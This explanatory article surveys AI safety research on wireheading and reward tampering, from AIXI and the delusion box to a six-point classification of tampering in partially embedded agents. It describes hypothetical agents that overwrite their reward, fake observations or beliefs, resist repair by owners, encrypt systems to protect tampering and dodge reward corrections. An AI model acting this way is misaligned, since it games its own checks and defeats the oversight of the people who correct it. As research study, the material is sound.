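# Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents, and Whether Rewarding Beliefs About the World Prevents It

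## What wireheading is, and what it means for an agent to be part of its world

In artificial intelligence, wireheading means getting high reward by altering the machinery that produces or reports reward, instead of doing the task. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) receives a number called the reward after each action and learns to make the total as high as possible. Designers choose the reward to track a task they want done, but an agent that can change the number directly can score well without doing the task.

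### From rats to cleaning robots

The word "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction, in which "wireheads" run electric current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. Niven could draw on real experiments. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that rats with an electrode in certain parts of the brain would repeatedly press a lever for a brief pulse of current, with no other reward.

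James Olds, then at McGill University, made the discovery by accident when he aimed an electrode at a part of a rat's mid-brain that controls sleep, and missed. The rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account of what came next. The experimenters withheld food from the rat for 24 hours, then put it on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms and gave it current at a point halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and always stopped there, without going on to the food.

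A later paper, *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), describes a rat that pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Another rat, with its electrode further forward in the brain, pressed 1,000 times in a one-hour session but only 1,000 times in a whole day when it had the lever all day, so stimulation at some sites could satisfy the animal.

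In the rat experiments, the experimenters installed the wire, and the animals only had to learn where the lever was. With AI systems, the worry is that a capable agent will find or build the lever itself. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot. To fill in some details, suppose that every minute a camera takes a picture of the room, and a small program writes a reward into the robot's memory: 0 if the picture shows no dirt, −1 if it does. The robot could get the higher reward by cleaning the room, but it could also cover the camera, since a black picture shows no dirt (Majha and colleagues credit this version to Dario Amodei and others). If it can inspect and change its own memory while running, it could also overwrite the reward.

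Cleaning gives the robot the lowest reward of these options, −1 for every minute the work takes. Closing its eyes gives 0 immediately, and the edit can give any number the memory can hold.

### The interaction loop and the belief state

Reinforcement learning treats the robot and its room as an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step *t*, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far.

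The robot never has the room itself to go on, only pictures of it. The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, set out for AI researchers. It has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, a set of actions and a set of possible observations;
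- a transition function *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- an observation function *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* when action *a* has led to *s′*;
- a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*), the expected reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

One picture can mislead, so the agent keeps a running summary of its past, the belief state *b*, which gives each possible state of the world a probability. If the agent computes it correctly, nothing else in its history would help it to earn more. After each action and observation the agent revises the belief state by Bayes' rule:

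$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum in the numerator gives how likely each state is after the action. The factor in front of it weights each state by how likely the new observation would be in that state. The denominator only rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the room is either clean or dirty, and the robot starts out believing with probability 0.2 that the room is clean. One pass of the brush cleans a dirty room half the time and never dirties a clean one. The camera then reports "no dirt" with probability 0.9 if the room is clean and 0.2 if it is dirty. The robot makes one pass, and the camera reports "no dirt".

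| Step | Clean | Dirty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pass | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| After the pass, before looking | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Multiplied by the chance of a "no dirt" report | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

Now suppose the robot skips the brush and covers its lens. A black picture is equally likely in a clean room and a dirty one, so both numbers are multiplied by the same factor and the probability of "clean" stays at 0.2. This is why it is attractive to reward the robot for what it believes about the room instead of for what it sees. But the result depends on a correct observation function. If the robot's software treated each black picture as an ordinary "no dirt" report, the same formula would raise the probability from 0.2 to about 0.96 in three pictures, even though the dirt would still be on the floor.

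The POMDP also idealises reward by making it a function of the true state of the world. A robot with that kind of reward would gain nothing from a covered lens, but nobody can build one. As Majha and colleagues point out, a real machine has to work out its reward from some observation of the state, and something can corrupt that observation.

### AIXI, an agent outside its world

Much of the theory of wireheading starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI does not know which world it is in. It considers every world that a computer program could generate, discards those that conflict with its experience, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step *m*. Hutter writes the choice at step *k* in one line:

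$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each *q* is a program that could be the world, and *U* is a universal computer that runs it on the agent's actions. The last sum includes only programs whose output matches the given observations and rewards. A program of length ℓ(*q*) bits gets weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*), so every extra bit halves its weight. The square brackets contain the rewards still to come. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs mean that the agent plans ahead by choosing the best action, averaging over the observations and rewards that might follow, choosing the best action after that, and so on to the end.

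No computer can carry out this calculation exactly, but programs that approximate it have learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being given the rules. AIXI serves mainly as a standard for comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats it as the upper limit of machine intelligence, using a measure of intelligence that is also uncomputable.

In the formula, actions go into the program *q*, and observations and rewards come out. Nothing the agent does can change the "max" signs, the weights or the rule that adds up the rewards. For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist". They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but does not think the game is running the player. An agent is dualistic if its actions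 affect the world but cannot directly alter its own inputs, reward, beliefs or code.

In 2012, Hutter asked whether AIXI, or something close to it, would hack its own reward system if someone put it into a physical robot, which he described as taking drugs. He guessed "likely no", since the agent would die early and lose its later rewards, but he referred readers to work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had imagined a "delusion box" with which an agent can replace its own observations. Majha and colleagues take the opposite view as known, writing that a capable enough approximation of AIXI would alter its own reward signal and citing a 2016 paper that Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt.

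### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what AIXI leaves out. Alexei plays a video game. He sees it only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Emmy plays real life, and she is part of it. Agents like Emmy differ from AIXI in four connected ways. They have no well-defined input and output channels. They are smaller than their world, so they cannot store an exact model of it, and the list of complete possible worlds that ordinary Bayesian reasoning starts from does not include the true one. They can reason about and improve themselves. They are made of the same sort of parts as everything around them.

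The cleaning robot's lens, the cable behind it and the chip that holds the reward are physical objects in the room, and an arm that can move a chair may be able to reach them.

A full theory of agents like Emmy does not exist yet. Orseau and Ring modelled a fully embedded agent, which is just some of the bits on the tape of the computer that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it makes a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. More recent work addresses one part of the problem at a time. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions along with their observations, mainly to study how such agents could predict one another and cooperate.

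Research on wireheading mostly uses a halfway case, the partially embedded agent. It keeps AIXI's loop of actions and observations, but its actions can also affect some, though not all, of its own parts. Majha and colleagues call an agent dualistic if, in the model, its action has a direct causal effect only on the state of the environment, and partially embedded otherwise. This lets a researcher expose one part at a time, such as the lens or the stored number, and ask what a reward-maximising agent would do with it. However, this setup still relies on the assumption that everyone agrees on what counts as an action and what counts as an observation, which Demski and Garrabrant deny.

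### How to read a causal influence diagram

The usual tool for that question is the causal influence diagram. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) draw the agent's decisions as squares, its rewards as diamonds and everything else as circles. A solid arrow stands for causal influence. A dotted arrow into a decision marks information the agent has when it decides.

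The cleaning robot's intended diagram is the chain action → room → picture → reward. The lens cap adds an arrow directly from action to picture, and the memory edit adds one directly from action to reward.

An agent has a reward-based reason to influence something only if it can affect that thing and that thing affects its reward. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision, through the thing, to a reward. The robot's picture is on such a path. If the reward came directly from the room instead, the picture could affect reward only through the robot's later actions, so the robot's only reason to influence the picture would be to make it more informative. For example, it might turn on a light, but it would have no reason to cover the lens.

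Everitt and colleagues hold that a diagram can establish that an agent has no such motive, but never that it has one. There can be no motive without a path, but whether a path creates one depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out. For example, if the reward program scored a black picture as −1, the arrows would stay the same, but the robot would have nothing to gain by closing its eyes.

### Wireheading and specification gaming

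An agent can also get undeserved reward without wireheading, through specification gaming, which means exploiting a flaw in how the reward function is defined while leaving the reward machinery intact. In a well-known case that Majha and colleagues cite, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle one spot and collect a reward there over and over instead of heading for the finishing line. The scoring worked exactly as its designers had written it, but they had rewarded the wrong thing.

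Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could potentially use this bug to maximise the score directly. This would be wireheading, because the agent would be changing the mechanism that keeps the score.

Authors define wireheading differently. Everitt and colleagues use the word for interference with the reward function's code or output, and have a separate name for interference with the function's inputs. Majha and colleagues apply it to all of these and to interference with the agent's beliefs, and acknowledge that this departs from the usual meaning. They also conjecture that an agent's goals can differ from its designers' only through wireheading or specification gaming.

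The robot with its eyes closed shows why the boundary is hard to draw. Its designers asked for a picture without dirt when they wanted a room without dirt, which looks like a bad specification, but the robot also got its reward by disabling its own camera. "Tampering" is the safer word for such cases because it covers any influence its designers did not intend the agent to have on its reward signal, reward function, senses or beliefs. This includes some behaviour the designers might welcome, since a robot that wiped a smear off its lens without being told to would also be changing its own senses. Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may include such helpful changes.

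## The delusion box: agents that can set their own inputs

A robot that covers its lens gets only a black picture, but a more capable machine might be able to show itself any picture. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, built a formal model of this possibility and asked which kinds of agent would take advantage of it. Their agents are variants of AIXI, so they learn about their world from scratch and have no limit on computing power. The paper contains no experiments. It presents seven results, which Ring and Orseau call "statements" with "arguments" because most fall short of theorems with proofs.

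### How the box works

The model splits the world into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment contains the room, the dirt and everything else the designers care about. The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent, and applies a function *d* that turns one observation into another.

The agent's action at step *t* also has two parts. One is an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment. The other is a program *d<sub>t</sub>* for the box to run. If the inner environment sends out the observation *o<sup>e</sup><sub>t</sub>*, the agent receives

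$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The agent can then load a program that, for example, returns a picture of a spotless room whatever the camera records. In the robot's causal diagram, the box adds the same arrow from action to picture as the lens cap does, but the agent now also chooses the picture.

The agent does not initially know that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to believe a box exists with whatever probability each argument requires. Their results therefore describe what an agent does after finding a box, but not how likely it is to find one.

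A delusion box only needs an observation to modify, so programmers can attach one to any reinforcement learning environment, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out. The paper argues for more natural versions, such as a detailed physics simulation in which an agent could distort its own view by altering the light waves around it.

### Four agents with different aims

AIXI adds up rewards. Ring and Orseau use a more general agent, which has a utility function *u*(*h*) that gives a number to each history *h* of actions and observations. A horizon function *w*(*t*, *k*) sets how much the utility at a later step *k* counts when the agent plans at step *t*. The value of a history is then

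$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a}\sum_{o}\rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

Here |*h*| is the length of the history and ρ gives the agent's probabilities. The first term is the weighted utility of the history so far, and the second is the expected value of the best next action. The four agents in the paper all plan this way and differ only in *u* and *w*.

| Agent | Utility | Future steps that count |
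|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1, which arrives as part of the observation | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet a fixed goal, otherwise 0 | All steps, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 for each observation it predicts correctly, otherwise 0 | The next *m* steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(*h*), minus the prior probability of the whole history | Only the step that is *m* steps away |

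The last utility function depends on ρ(*h*), the total prior weight of the possible worlds that fit the agent's history. An observation that rules out many of these worlds lowers ρ(*h*) and raises the utility, so this agent does best when it learns as much as possible about which world it is in.

### The reward-seeker's threshold

The reward-seeker can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it should do so depends on *P*, the probability it assigns to a box existing, and on *r*, the average reward it expects per step if it leaves the box alone.

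If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 per step when there is a box and at least 0 when there is not, so this plan is worth at least *P* per step. If it leaves the box alone, it gets *r* when there is a box and at most 1 when there is not, so this plan is worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The first plan must be better once

$$P > Pr + 1 - P, \qquad\text{which rearranges to}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

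For *r* = 0.5 the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. An agent that is 70% sure that the box works can expect a reward of at least 0.70 per step from using it and at most 0.65 from ordinary work. At 60% the two bounds are 0.60 and 0.70, so they don't determine which option has the higher expected reward.

Ring and Orseau say that the agent will use the box "no later than" this point, because both bounds are as unfavourable to the box as possible. They assume that a failed attempt earns no reward and that honest work would earn full reward in a world without a box. If honest work instead earned 0.5 with or without a box, the agent would switch when *P* passed 0.5.

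The threshold is higher for an agent that does well honestly. It is 0.91 for *r* = 0.9 and approaches 1 as *r* does. Better performance at the task therefore delays the switch to the box, but cannot prevent it as long as honest work yields less than the maximum reward and the agent can become nearly certain that the box works.

A better model of the world does not help either. Hibbard (2011) notes in *Model-based Utility Functions* that the argument works for any way of assigning the probabilities ρ. Ring and Orseau add that the Gödel machine would use the box too. This machine, designed by Jürgen Schmidhuber, is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Using the box increases that utility, so the proof requirement does not prevent it.

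The reward-seeker only has to falsify one number, its reward. It can leave the rest of each observation unchanged and so keep an accurate view of the room. Ring and Orseau compare its behaviour to human drug use, except that the agent keeps both its ability to reason and its information about the world.

### Agents that blind themselves

The goal-seeker has to falsify more, because its goal depends on the observations themselves. Suppose that the shortest series of observations that meets the goal has length *n*, and that reaching the goal honestly takes *l* steps. Each step of delay halves the utility, so using the box is worth at least *P* × 2<sup>−*n*</sup> and working is worth at most 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The agent will use the box no later than when

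$$P > 2^{\,n-l}$$

If the goal is one picture of a clean room and cleaning takes ten steps, the threshold is 2<sup>−9</sup>, or about 0.002. This agent would try to use a delusion box even if it were more than 99% sure that none existed. If cleaning took two steps, the threshold would be 0.5. The ten-step threshold is so low because the steep discount makes a reward that takes ten steps of cleaning worth very little, so the result doesn't apply to agents with goals in general.

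The argument about the prediction-seeker is based on counting errors. An ideal predictor makes roughly −log ρ(*q*) mistakes before it has learned a world *q*, since each mistake rules out at least half of the worlds (by weight) that it still considered possible. It makes fewer mistakes learning a simple world than a complex one, because simple worlds have higher prior weight. But the agent only has to learn that there is a box, not exactly which world it is in, and the worlds with boxes have a greater combined weight than the true world alone.

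Suppose the box worlds together have a prior weight of 1/8, and the true world has a weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>. With logarithms to base 2, the agent needs about three mistakes to become convinced that it is in a box world and about a thousand to learn the true world. Once it is convinced of the box, it can program the box to show a perfectly predictable sequence, such as the same picture forever, and make no more mistakes.

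Both agents overwrite what the inner environment sends them, so unlike the reward-seeker, they can no longer see what is happening in the room.

### The knowledge-seeker and the problem of noise

The knowledge-seeker learns little from a picture that it programmed itself, because every possible world with a box would return the same picture. The agent therefore cannot use it to distinguish between those worlds. An agent that only watched its own programs could never bring ρ(*h*) below the combined weight of all the box worlds. To lower ρ(*h*) further, it needs observations from the inner environment.

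Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal knowledge-seeker "will not consistently use the delusion box", which leaves open the possibility that it uses the box occasionally. Their conclusion applies to an idealised agent that already knows the true world when it plans, though its utility still depends on the prior ρ. They expect the version that has to learn to behave similarly, but they do not show it. On this basis, they suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for artificial general intelligence.

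The argument has a gap if the box can produce random output. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, the knowledge-seeker may prefer real observations if the box's programs cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability. Ring and Orseau's worlds are deterministic programs, so the problem does not arise in their model. But if the box could toss a fair coin, each toss would halve the probability of the history. After ten tosses, ρ(*h*) would be about a thousandth of its earlier value, although the agent would have learned nothing about the room.

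*AIXIjs* (2017) reports a very similar result in a small simulation. It placed several knowledge-seeking agents in a gridworld, a simple world made of square tiles, where a tile right next to the starting position emitted random observations. An agent with Ring and Orseau's kind of utility function stopped exploring and watched the noise, as did a variant that uses the logarithm of the probability. The tile was part of the world, not a box the agents could program, so the experiment tests the weakness in the utility function but not the delusion box itself.

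A third agent in the same experiment ignored the tile and explored normally. It is rewarded for information gain, a correction from Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) informally describes information gain as a reduction in the agent's uncertainty about its model. An agent that already knows a coin is fair gains no information by watching more flips. Orseau and colleagues proved that their agent does not treat noise as information and that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

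The corrected agent still has no incentive to clean. It would examine the dirt for as long as it could learn something from it. Hibbard makes a similar complaint about the original version, calling its utility and horizon functions "very specialized". He looks for a solution that would work for agents with other jobs.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far the agents have nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing can happen to them. In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code in the inner environment, where the world can read and change it. The agent can also propose new code for itself as a third part of its action. An infinitely fast computer outside the world still runs the code, so the agent is only partially embedded and the world cannot slow it down.

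For comparison they define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 if it is not. Their claim is that the best reward-seeker with a delusion box behaves exactly like the best survival agent. They argue for it in a special case with these conditions:

- The agent's code can only be the original or one particular replacement, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to give a reward of 0.
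- The box can change the reward while passing on everything else the inner environment sent, including the true reward.
- Both agents already know how their world works, and they plan over the same number of steps.

Under these conditions, a reward-seeker always gets 1 if its code is intact, because it sets the box to 1, and always gets 0 if the world has turned it into the simpleton. Its reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility function, which is 1 exactly when the code is intact. Two agents with the same utility function, horizon and knowledge will choose equally good plans.

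Once the cleaning robot has fixed its reward at the maximum, dirt no longer affects its score. Only a change to the robot, such as a repair by its owner, can still lower the score. The second condition matters because the robot can still see the owner coming.

The argument depends heavily on what the replacement does. If the simpleton left the box set to 1, the agent would get full reward even if it were rewritten, so it would have no reason to protect its code. Ring and Orseau believe that the result has "a more general meaning" and holds under reasonable circumstances, and they expect a learning agent to behave the same way in the limit. They don't argue for either extension as precisely as they do for the special case.

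The other agents face harder choices. The prediction-seeker also needs to keep its code intact, but using the box blinds it to threats, and watching the real world for them leads to prediction errors. The goal-seeker might first make itself safe, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could do by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box. Or it might just pursue its goal in the real world. The knowledge-seeker also needs to survive, but survival gives it no utility unless it keeps learning, so it does not become a survival agent.

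Whether rewards are positive or negative also matters. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define death as the point after which an agent receives no more observations or rewards, which has the same value to the agent as a reward of 0 forever. They prove that an agent that knows its world avoids certain, immediate death if rewards are never negative, as in Ring and Orseau's model. If all rewards are negative and a fatal action is available, the agent takes it.

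The cleaning robot's rewards run from −1 to 0. With a delusion box, it could give itself 0 at every step. In this model, that has the same value as being dead, so the robot would have no reward-based reason to resist being switched off. If the rewards ran from 0 to 1 instead, it would have such a reason, even though the task would be the same.

Martin and colleagues also find that AIXI, which has to learn about its world, becomes more confident that its actions are safe the longer it survives, whatever the true risk. It never observes its own death, so all its evidence comes from times when it survived. A learning agent could therefore value survival and still be bad at judging danger.

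In a follow-up, Orseau and Ring go further and let the environment alter the agent's memory. They show that in certain environments an agent can be optimal only if it acts partly at random.

### What the failing agents have in common

The reward-seeker, the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker compute their utility from observations that have already passed through the box. None of their utility functions refers to the inner environment, so none gives a lower score when the observations stop matching it.

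Making an agent keep its original goal does not solve this. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an agent will make only harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges the future by its current utility function. For example, a chess program that met both conditions would refuse to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, because its future self would play worse chess. But the paper points out that the theorem does not rule out the program altering the chessboard software to report a win, and refers to Ring and Orseau for a model of that case.

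Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, reach a similar conclusion. An agent that scores imagined futures with its current reward function gains nothing from overwriting the reward later, but it still gains from false observations that the function scores highly. They write that the false observations are harder to fix, partly because observations come earlier in the causal chain, in a part the agent does not observe.

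More experience may not correct the agent either. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an agent that receives a large reward whenever its designers like the state of the world. The agent may conclude that what they like is the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

Hibbard responded to Ring and Orseau by computing utility from a model of the world that the agent learns, instead of directly from its observations. A robot with that kind of utility would gain nothing from covering its lens or from a picture it knew it had made. But the utility has to depend on what the model implies about the room, and not every utility function that uses the model does. The prediction-seeker's utility depends on its model's predictions, but the agent still uses the box because it tests those predictions against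 the altered observations.

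## Six places where a partially embedded agent can tamper

Ring and Orseau's delusion box gives an agent control over only its observations. A robot that can reach its own memory and code could tamper with those too. Majha and colleagues start from AIXI, move its parts into the world one at a time, and identify six points where an agent could tamper.

### The six points

Three of the points are functions. The observation function *O<sub>t</sub>* turns the state of the world into an observation. The belief update function *B<sub>t</sub>* turns the history of actions and observations into a belief state. The reward function *R<sub>t</sub>* produces the reward. The designers write the first version of each function and never revise it, but the agent's actions can change all three:

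$$O_t = f_O(O_{t-1}, s_t, a_t) \qquad B_t = f_B(B_{t-1}, s_t, a_t) \qquad R_t = f_R(R_{t-1}, s_t, a_t)$$

Each function depends on its own previous version, the state of the world *s<sub>t</sub>* and the agent's action *a<sub>t</sub>*. The other three points are the outputs of these functions: the observation *o<sub>t</sub>*, the belief state *b<sub>t</sub>* and the reward *r<sub>t</sub>*. An agent might overwrite an output without changing the function that normally produces it.

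| Point | What the cleaning robot would do | Result in the equations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reward signal | Write the highest possible number over its current reward | *r<sub>t</sub>* = *r*<sub>max</sub>, whatever *R<sub>t</sub>* returns |
| 2. Reward function | Replace the scoring program with one that always returns the highest reward | *R<sub>t</sub>* gives *r*<sub>max</sub> for every input |
| 3. Observation signal | Feed itself a stored picture of a spotless room | *o<sub>t</sub>* = *o*<sub>max</sub>, the observation with the highest reward |
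| 4. Observation function | Reprogram the camera to produce that picture in any room | *O<sub>t</sub>*(*s*) = *o*<sub>max</sub> for every state *s* |
| 5. Belief | Write "certainly clean" into the memory that holds its beliefs | *b<sub>t</sub>* = *b*<sub>max</sub>, the belief with the highest reward |
| 6. Belief update function | Rewrite the update program so that any picture leads to "certainly clean" | *B<sub>t</sub>* gives *b*<sub>max</sub> for every history |

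If the robot falsifies its observations or beliefs, the original scoring program still computes the reward, so the robot can get at most 0 per minute. Tampering at points 1 and 2 has no such limit.

Everitt and Hutter point out that a change to the reward signal affects only the current step, while a change to the reward function can keep producing reward at later steps. The robot would have to overwrite its reward every minute, but would only have to replace the scoring program once. The same contrast could apply to observations, but Majha and colleagues assume that an agent that tampers with its observation signal sets all its future observations at once. In their model, tampering at point 3 therefore has the same effect as tampering at point 4, and the two differ only in where the agent intervenes.

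### How the wiring creates a motive

Which of these points are worth attacking depends on what the reward function takes as its input. Majha and colleagues compare three arrangements.

In the first case, the reward comes directly from the state of the world, *r<sub>t</sub>* = *R<sub>t</sub>*(*s<sub>t</sub>*). The robot could still gain by overwriting its reward or its reward function, but not by faking a picture. In the diagrams, the dashed arrows to the observation signal and the observation function mark changes that the agent can make but has no incentive to.

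The second arrangement computes reward from observations, *r<sub>t</sub>* = *R<sub>t</sub>*(*o<sub>t</sub>*), or more generally from the whole history of actions and observations. The picture now affects the score, so points 3 and 4 become worth attacking, and points 1 and 2 still are. The robot has the same body and abilities in both arrangements, and only the input to its scoring program differs.

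The third arrangement computes reward from beliefs, *r<sub>t</sub>* = *R<sub>t</sub>*(*b<sub>t</sub>*). Covering the lens no longer raises the reward if the robot updates its beliefs properly. However, the belief and the program that updates it now affect the reward, so the robot may have a reason to alter them. Observations still affect the reward through the belief, so a fake picture raises the reward if the update function treats it as real evidence, but not if the function accounts for the robot having made it.

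Majha and colleagues say exact Bayesian updating would seem to leave the agent no room to influence its beliefs, but that it is "unclear whether this is the case". Their own example suggests that a robot that performs every update perfectly may still be able to find where the result is stored in memory and edit it there. They demonstrated points 1 to 4 in gridworlds, but not points 5 and 6.

### Defining a wirehead-vulnerable agent

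Majha and colleagues wanted a definition of wireheading that would apply to any kind of agent in any environment, so they based it on the agent's behaviour and not on how it represents reward. For an environment *q*, they write Π(*q*) for the set of all possible policies, Π<sup>D</sup>(*q*) for "the set of policies for the dualistic agent" and Π<sup>P</sup>(*q*) for the same set for the partially embedded agent. Three further definitions build on these sets:

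- An environment is *non-simple* if Π(*q*) differs from both Π<sup>D</sup>(*q*) and Π<sup>P</sup>(*q*).
- A partially embedded agent is *wirehead-vulnerable* if Π<sup>D</sup>(*q*) ≠ Π<sup>P</sup>(*q*) in every non-simple environment.
- It is *strongly wirehead-vulnerable* if the two sets have no policy in common in any non-simple environment.

The definitions do not specify which policies belong in the two sets. Suppose each set contains every policy the agent could follow. A partially embedded robot can do everything a dualistic robot can, and may also be able to do things like edit its memory. Its set would then contain all possible policies, so there would be no non-simple environments to check, and both kinds of vulnerability would hold trivially for every partially embedded agent.

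The definitions make more sense if each set contains only the agent's best policies. The paper's abstract supports this reading, since it describes wirehead-vulnerable agents as ones that "choose to behave differently" from dualistic agents. Under this reading, a simple environment is one where every policy is equally good for one of the two agents, so we can't learn anything from that agent's choices.

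For example, suppose a robot with a reward based on pictures has ten minutes in a dirty room and gets −1 for every minute in which its picture shows dirt. It can clean, which takes three minutes and gives a total of −3, or wait, which gives −10. A partially embedded robot can also cover its lens immediately, for a total of 0. The dualistic robot's only best policy is to clean, and the partially embedded robot's is to cover the lens, so they have no best policy in common, as strong vulnerability requires. If covering the lens also took three minutes, cleaning and covering would both be best for the partially embedded robot. The two robots' sets of best policies would then differ but overlap, which fits the weaker definition. Majha and colleagues say that agents of the weaker kind may sometimes wirehead, and that it is unclear how to tell the two kinds apart reliably.

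Even on this reading, the word "every" makes the definition too strict. In a room where the lens cap is jammed and the robot has no other way to tamper, cleaning is the best policy for both robots, so the sets are equal. The environment is also non-simple, because waiting is worse. Because of this one room, the robot would not count as wirehead-vulnerable, even if it covered its lens in every other room. A definition that required a difference in *some* environment would be closer to the ordinary meaning of "vulnerable".

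### Does wiping the lens count?

Suppose the robot wipes a smear off its lens and then cleans the room. Majha and colleagues write that an agent is wireheading if it acts on anything other than the state. The robot would therefore be wireheading, even though it has done its task and can now do it better.

The diagram is the same for this case and the lens cap case, because in both the robot acts on its camera, the camera changes the picture, and the picture changes the reward.

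Majha and colleagues discuss two kinds of desirable change that their definition might wrongly include. An agent might repair a reward function that its designers got wrong, but they find it hard to imagine what would motivate it to do so without a human involved. They think it more likely that an agent would improve its observation function to collect better data for its own goals. They see a trade-off between allowing agents to correct themselves, which makes them harder to predict, and forbidding it, which means they improve less.

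The definition can also miss cases of self-deception. Everitt and Hutter describe a vacuum cleaner that gets reward for not seeing dirt and points its sensors at a clean part of the room. By the definition, this is wireheading if the direction of the sensors is part of the observation function, but not if it is part of the state of the world, because then the vacuum cleaner has acted only on the state. A modeller could even treat a lens cap as part of the state, which would let a dualistic robot block its own view. Majha and colleagues acknowledge that drawing the line between state and observation is a difficult modelling choice.

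### Other ways to draw the boundary

Majha and colleagues based their work on Everitt and Hutter's 2018 classification. Everitt and Hutter drew a causal diagram of everything the agent could influence and asked two questions about each item. Could it be wrong or misleading as it stands? Could the agent's actions, or some other cause, change it? For agents with a fixed reward function, the second question leads to three places to tamper: the reward signal, the reward function and the observations. Majha and colleagues separated the observation signal from the observation function and added the two places for beliefs.

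The longest example in the 2018 report is an imaginary automated system administrator. It notices that a variable in the computer's memory matches its reward almost perfectly, and finds that changing the variable can raise the reward far beyond the normal range. It then starts to encrypt the system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. Changing the variable is tampering at point 1. Encrypting the system is an ordinary action on the world, but the agent does it to protect the tampering.

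The two questions separate the vacuum cleaner, whose observations are misleading, from a surveillance system that short-circuits its cameras so that it sees no crime. But the distinction between a faulty sensor and a tampered one is hard to apply consistently. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter described a self-driving car that finds a bug in its satellite navigation and uses it to appear to be at its destination, and they classed this as an error in the observation function. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues list nearly the same example as tampering.

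The 2021 paper divides reward tampering into two kinds. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking a condition the designers relied on. An agent tampers with the function's input if it changes the relationship between the observations and the features of the world that matter for the task "beyond its intended range of variation". Points 1 and 2 belong to the first kind, and points 3 and 4 to the second.

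The designers expect the picture to change when the robot turns its head, and would presumably be happy for it to wipe a smear off the lens, so both actions are within the intended range and neither is tampering. Taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens is tampering. The camera still works normally and shows whatever is in front of it, but the relationship between the picture and the dirt has changed. The phrase about features that matter for the task is needed to cover this case.

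The condition on reward functions also covers avoiding a correction, which the six points leave out. Everitt and colleagues imagine a gridworld where the agent should collect diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent passes by. The designers rely on the agent not walking around the user, so an agent that does so is tampering, even though it leaves the reward function unchanged. In Majha and colleagues' model, nobody updates the reward function after the start, so there is no correction to avoid.

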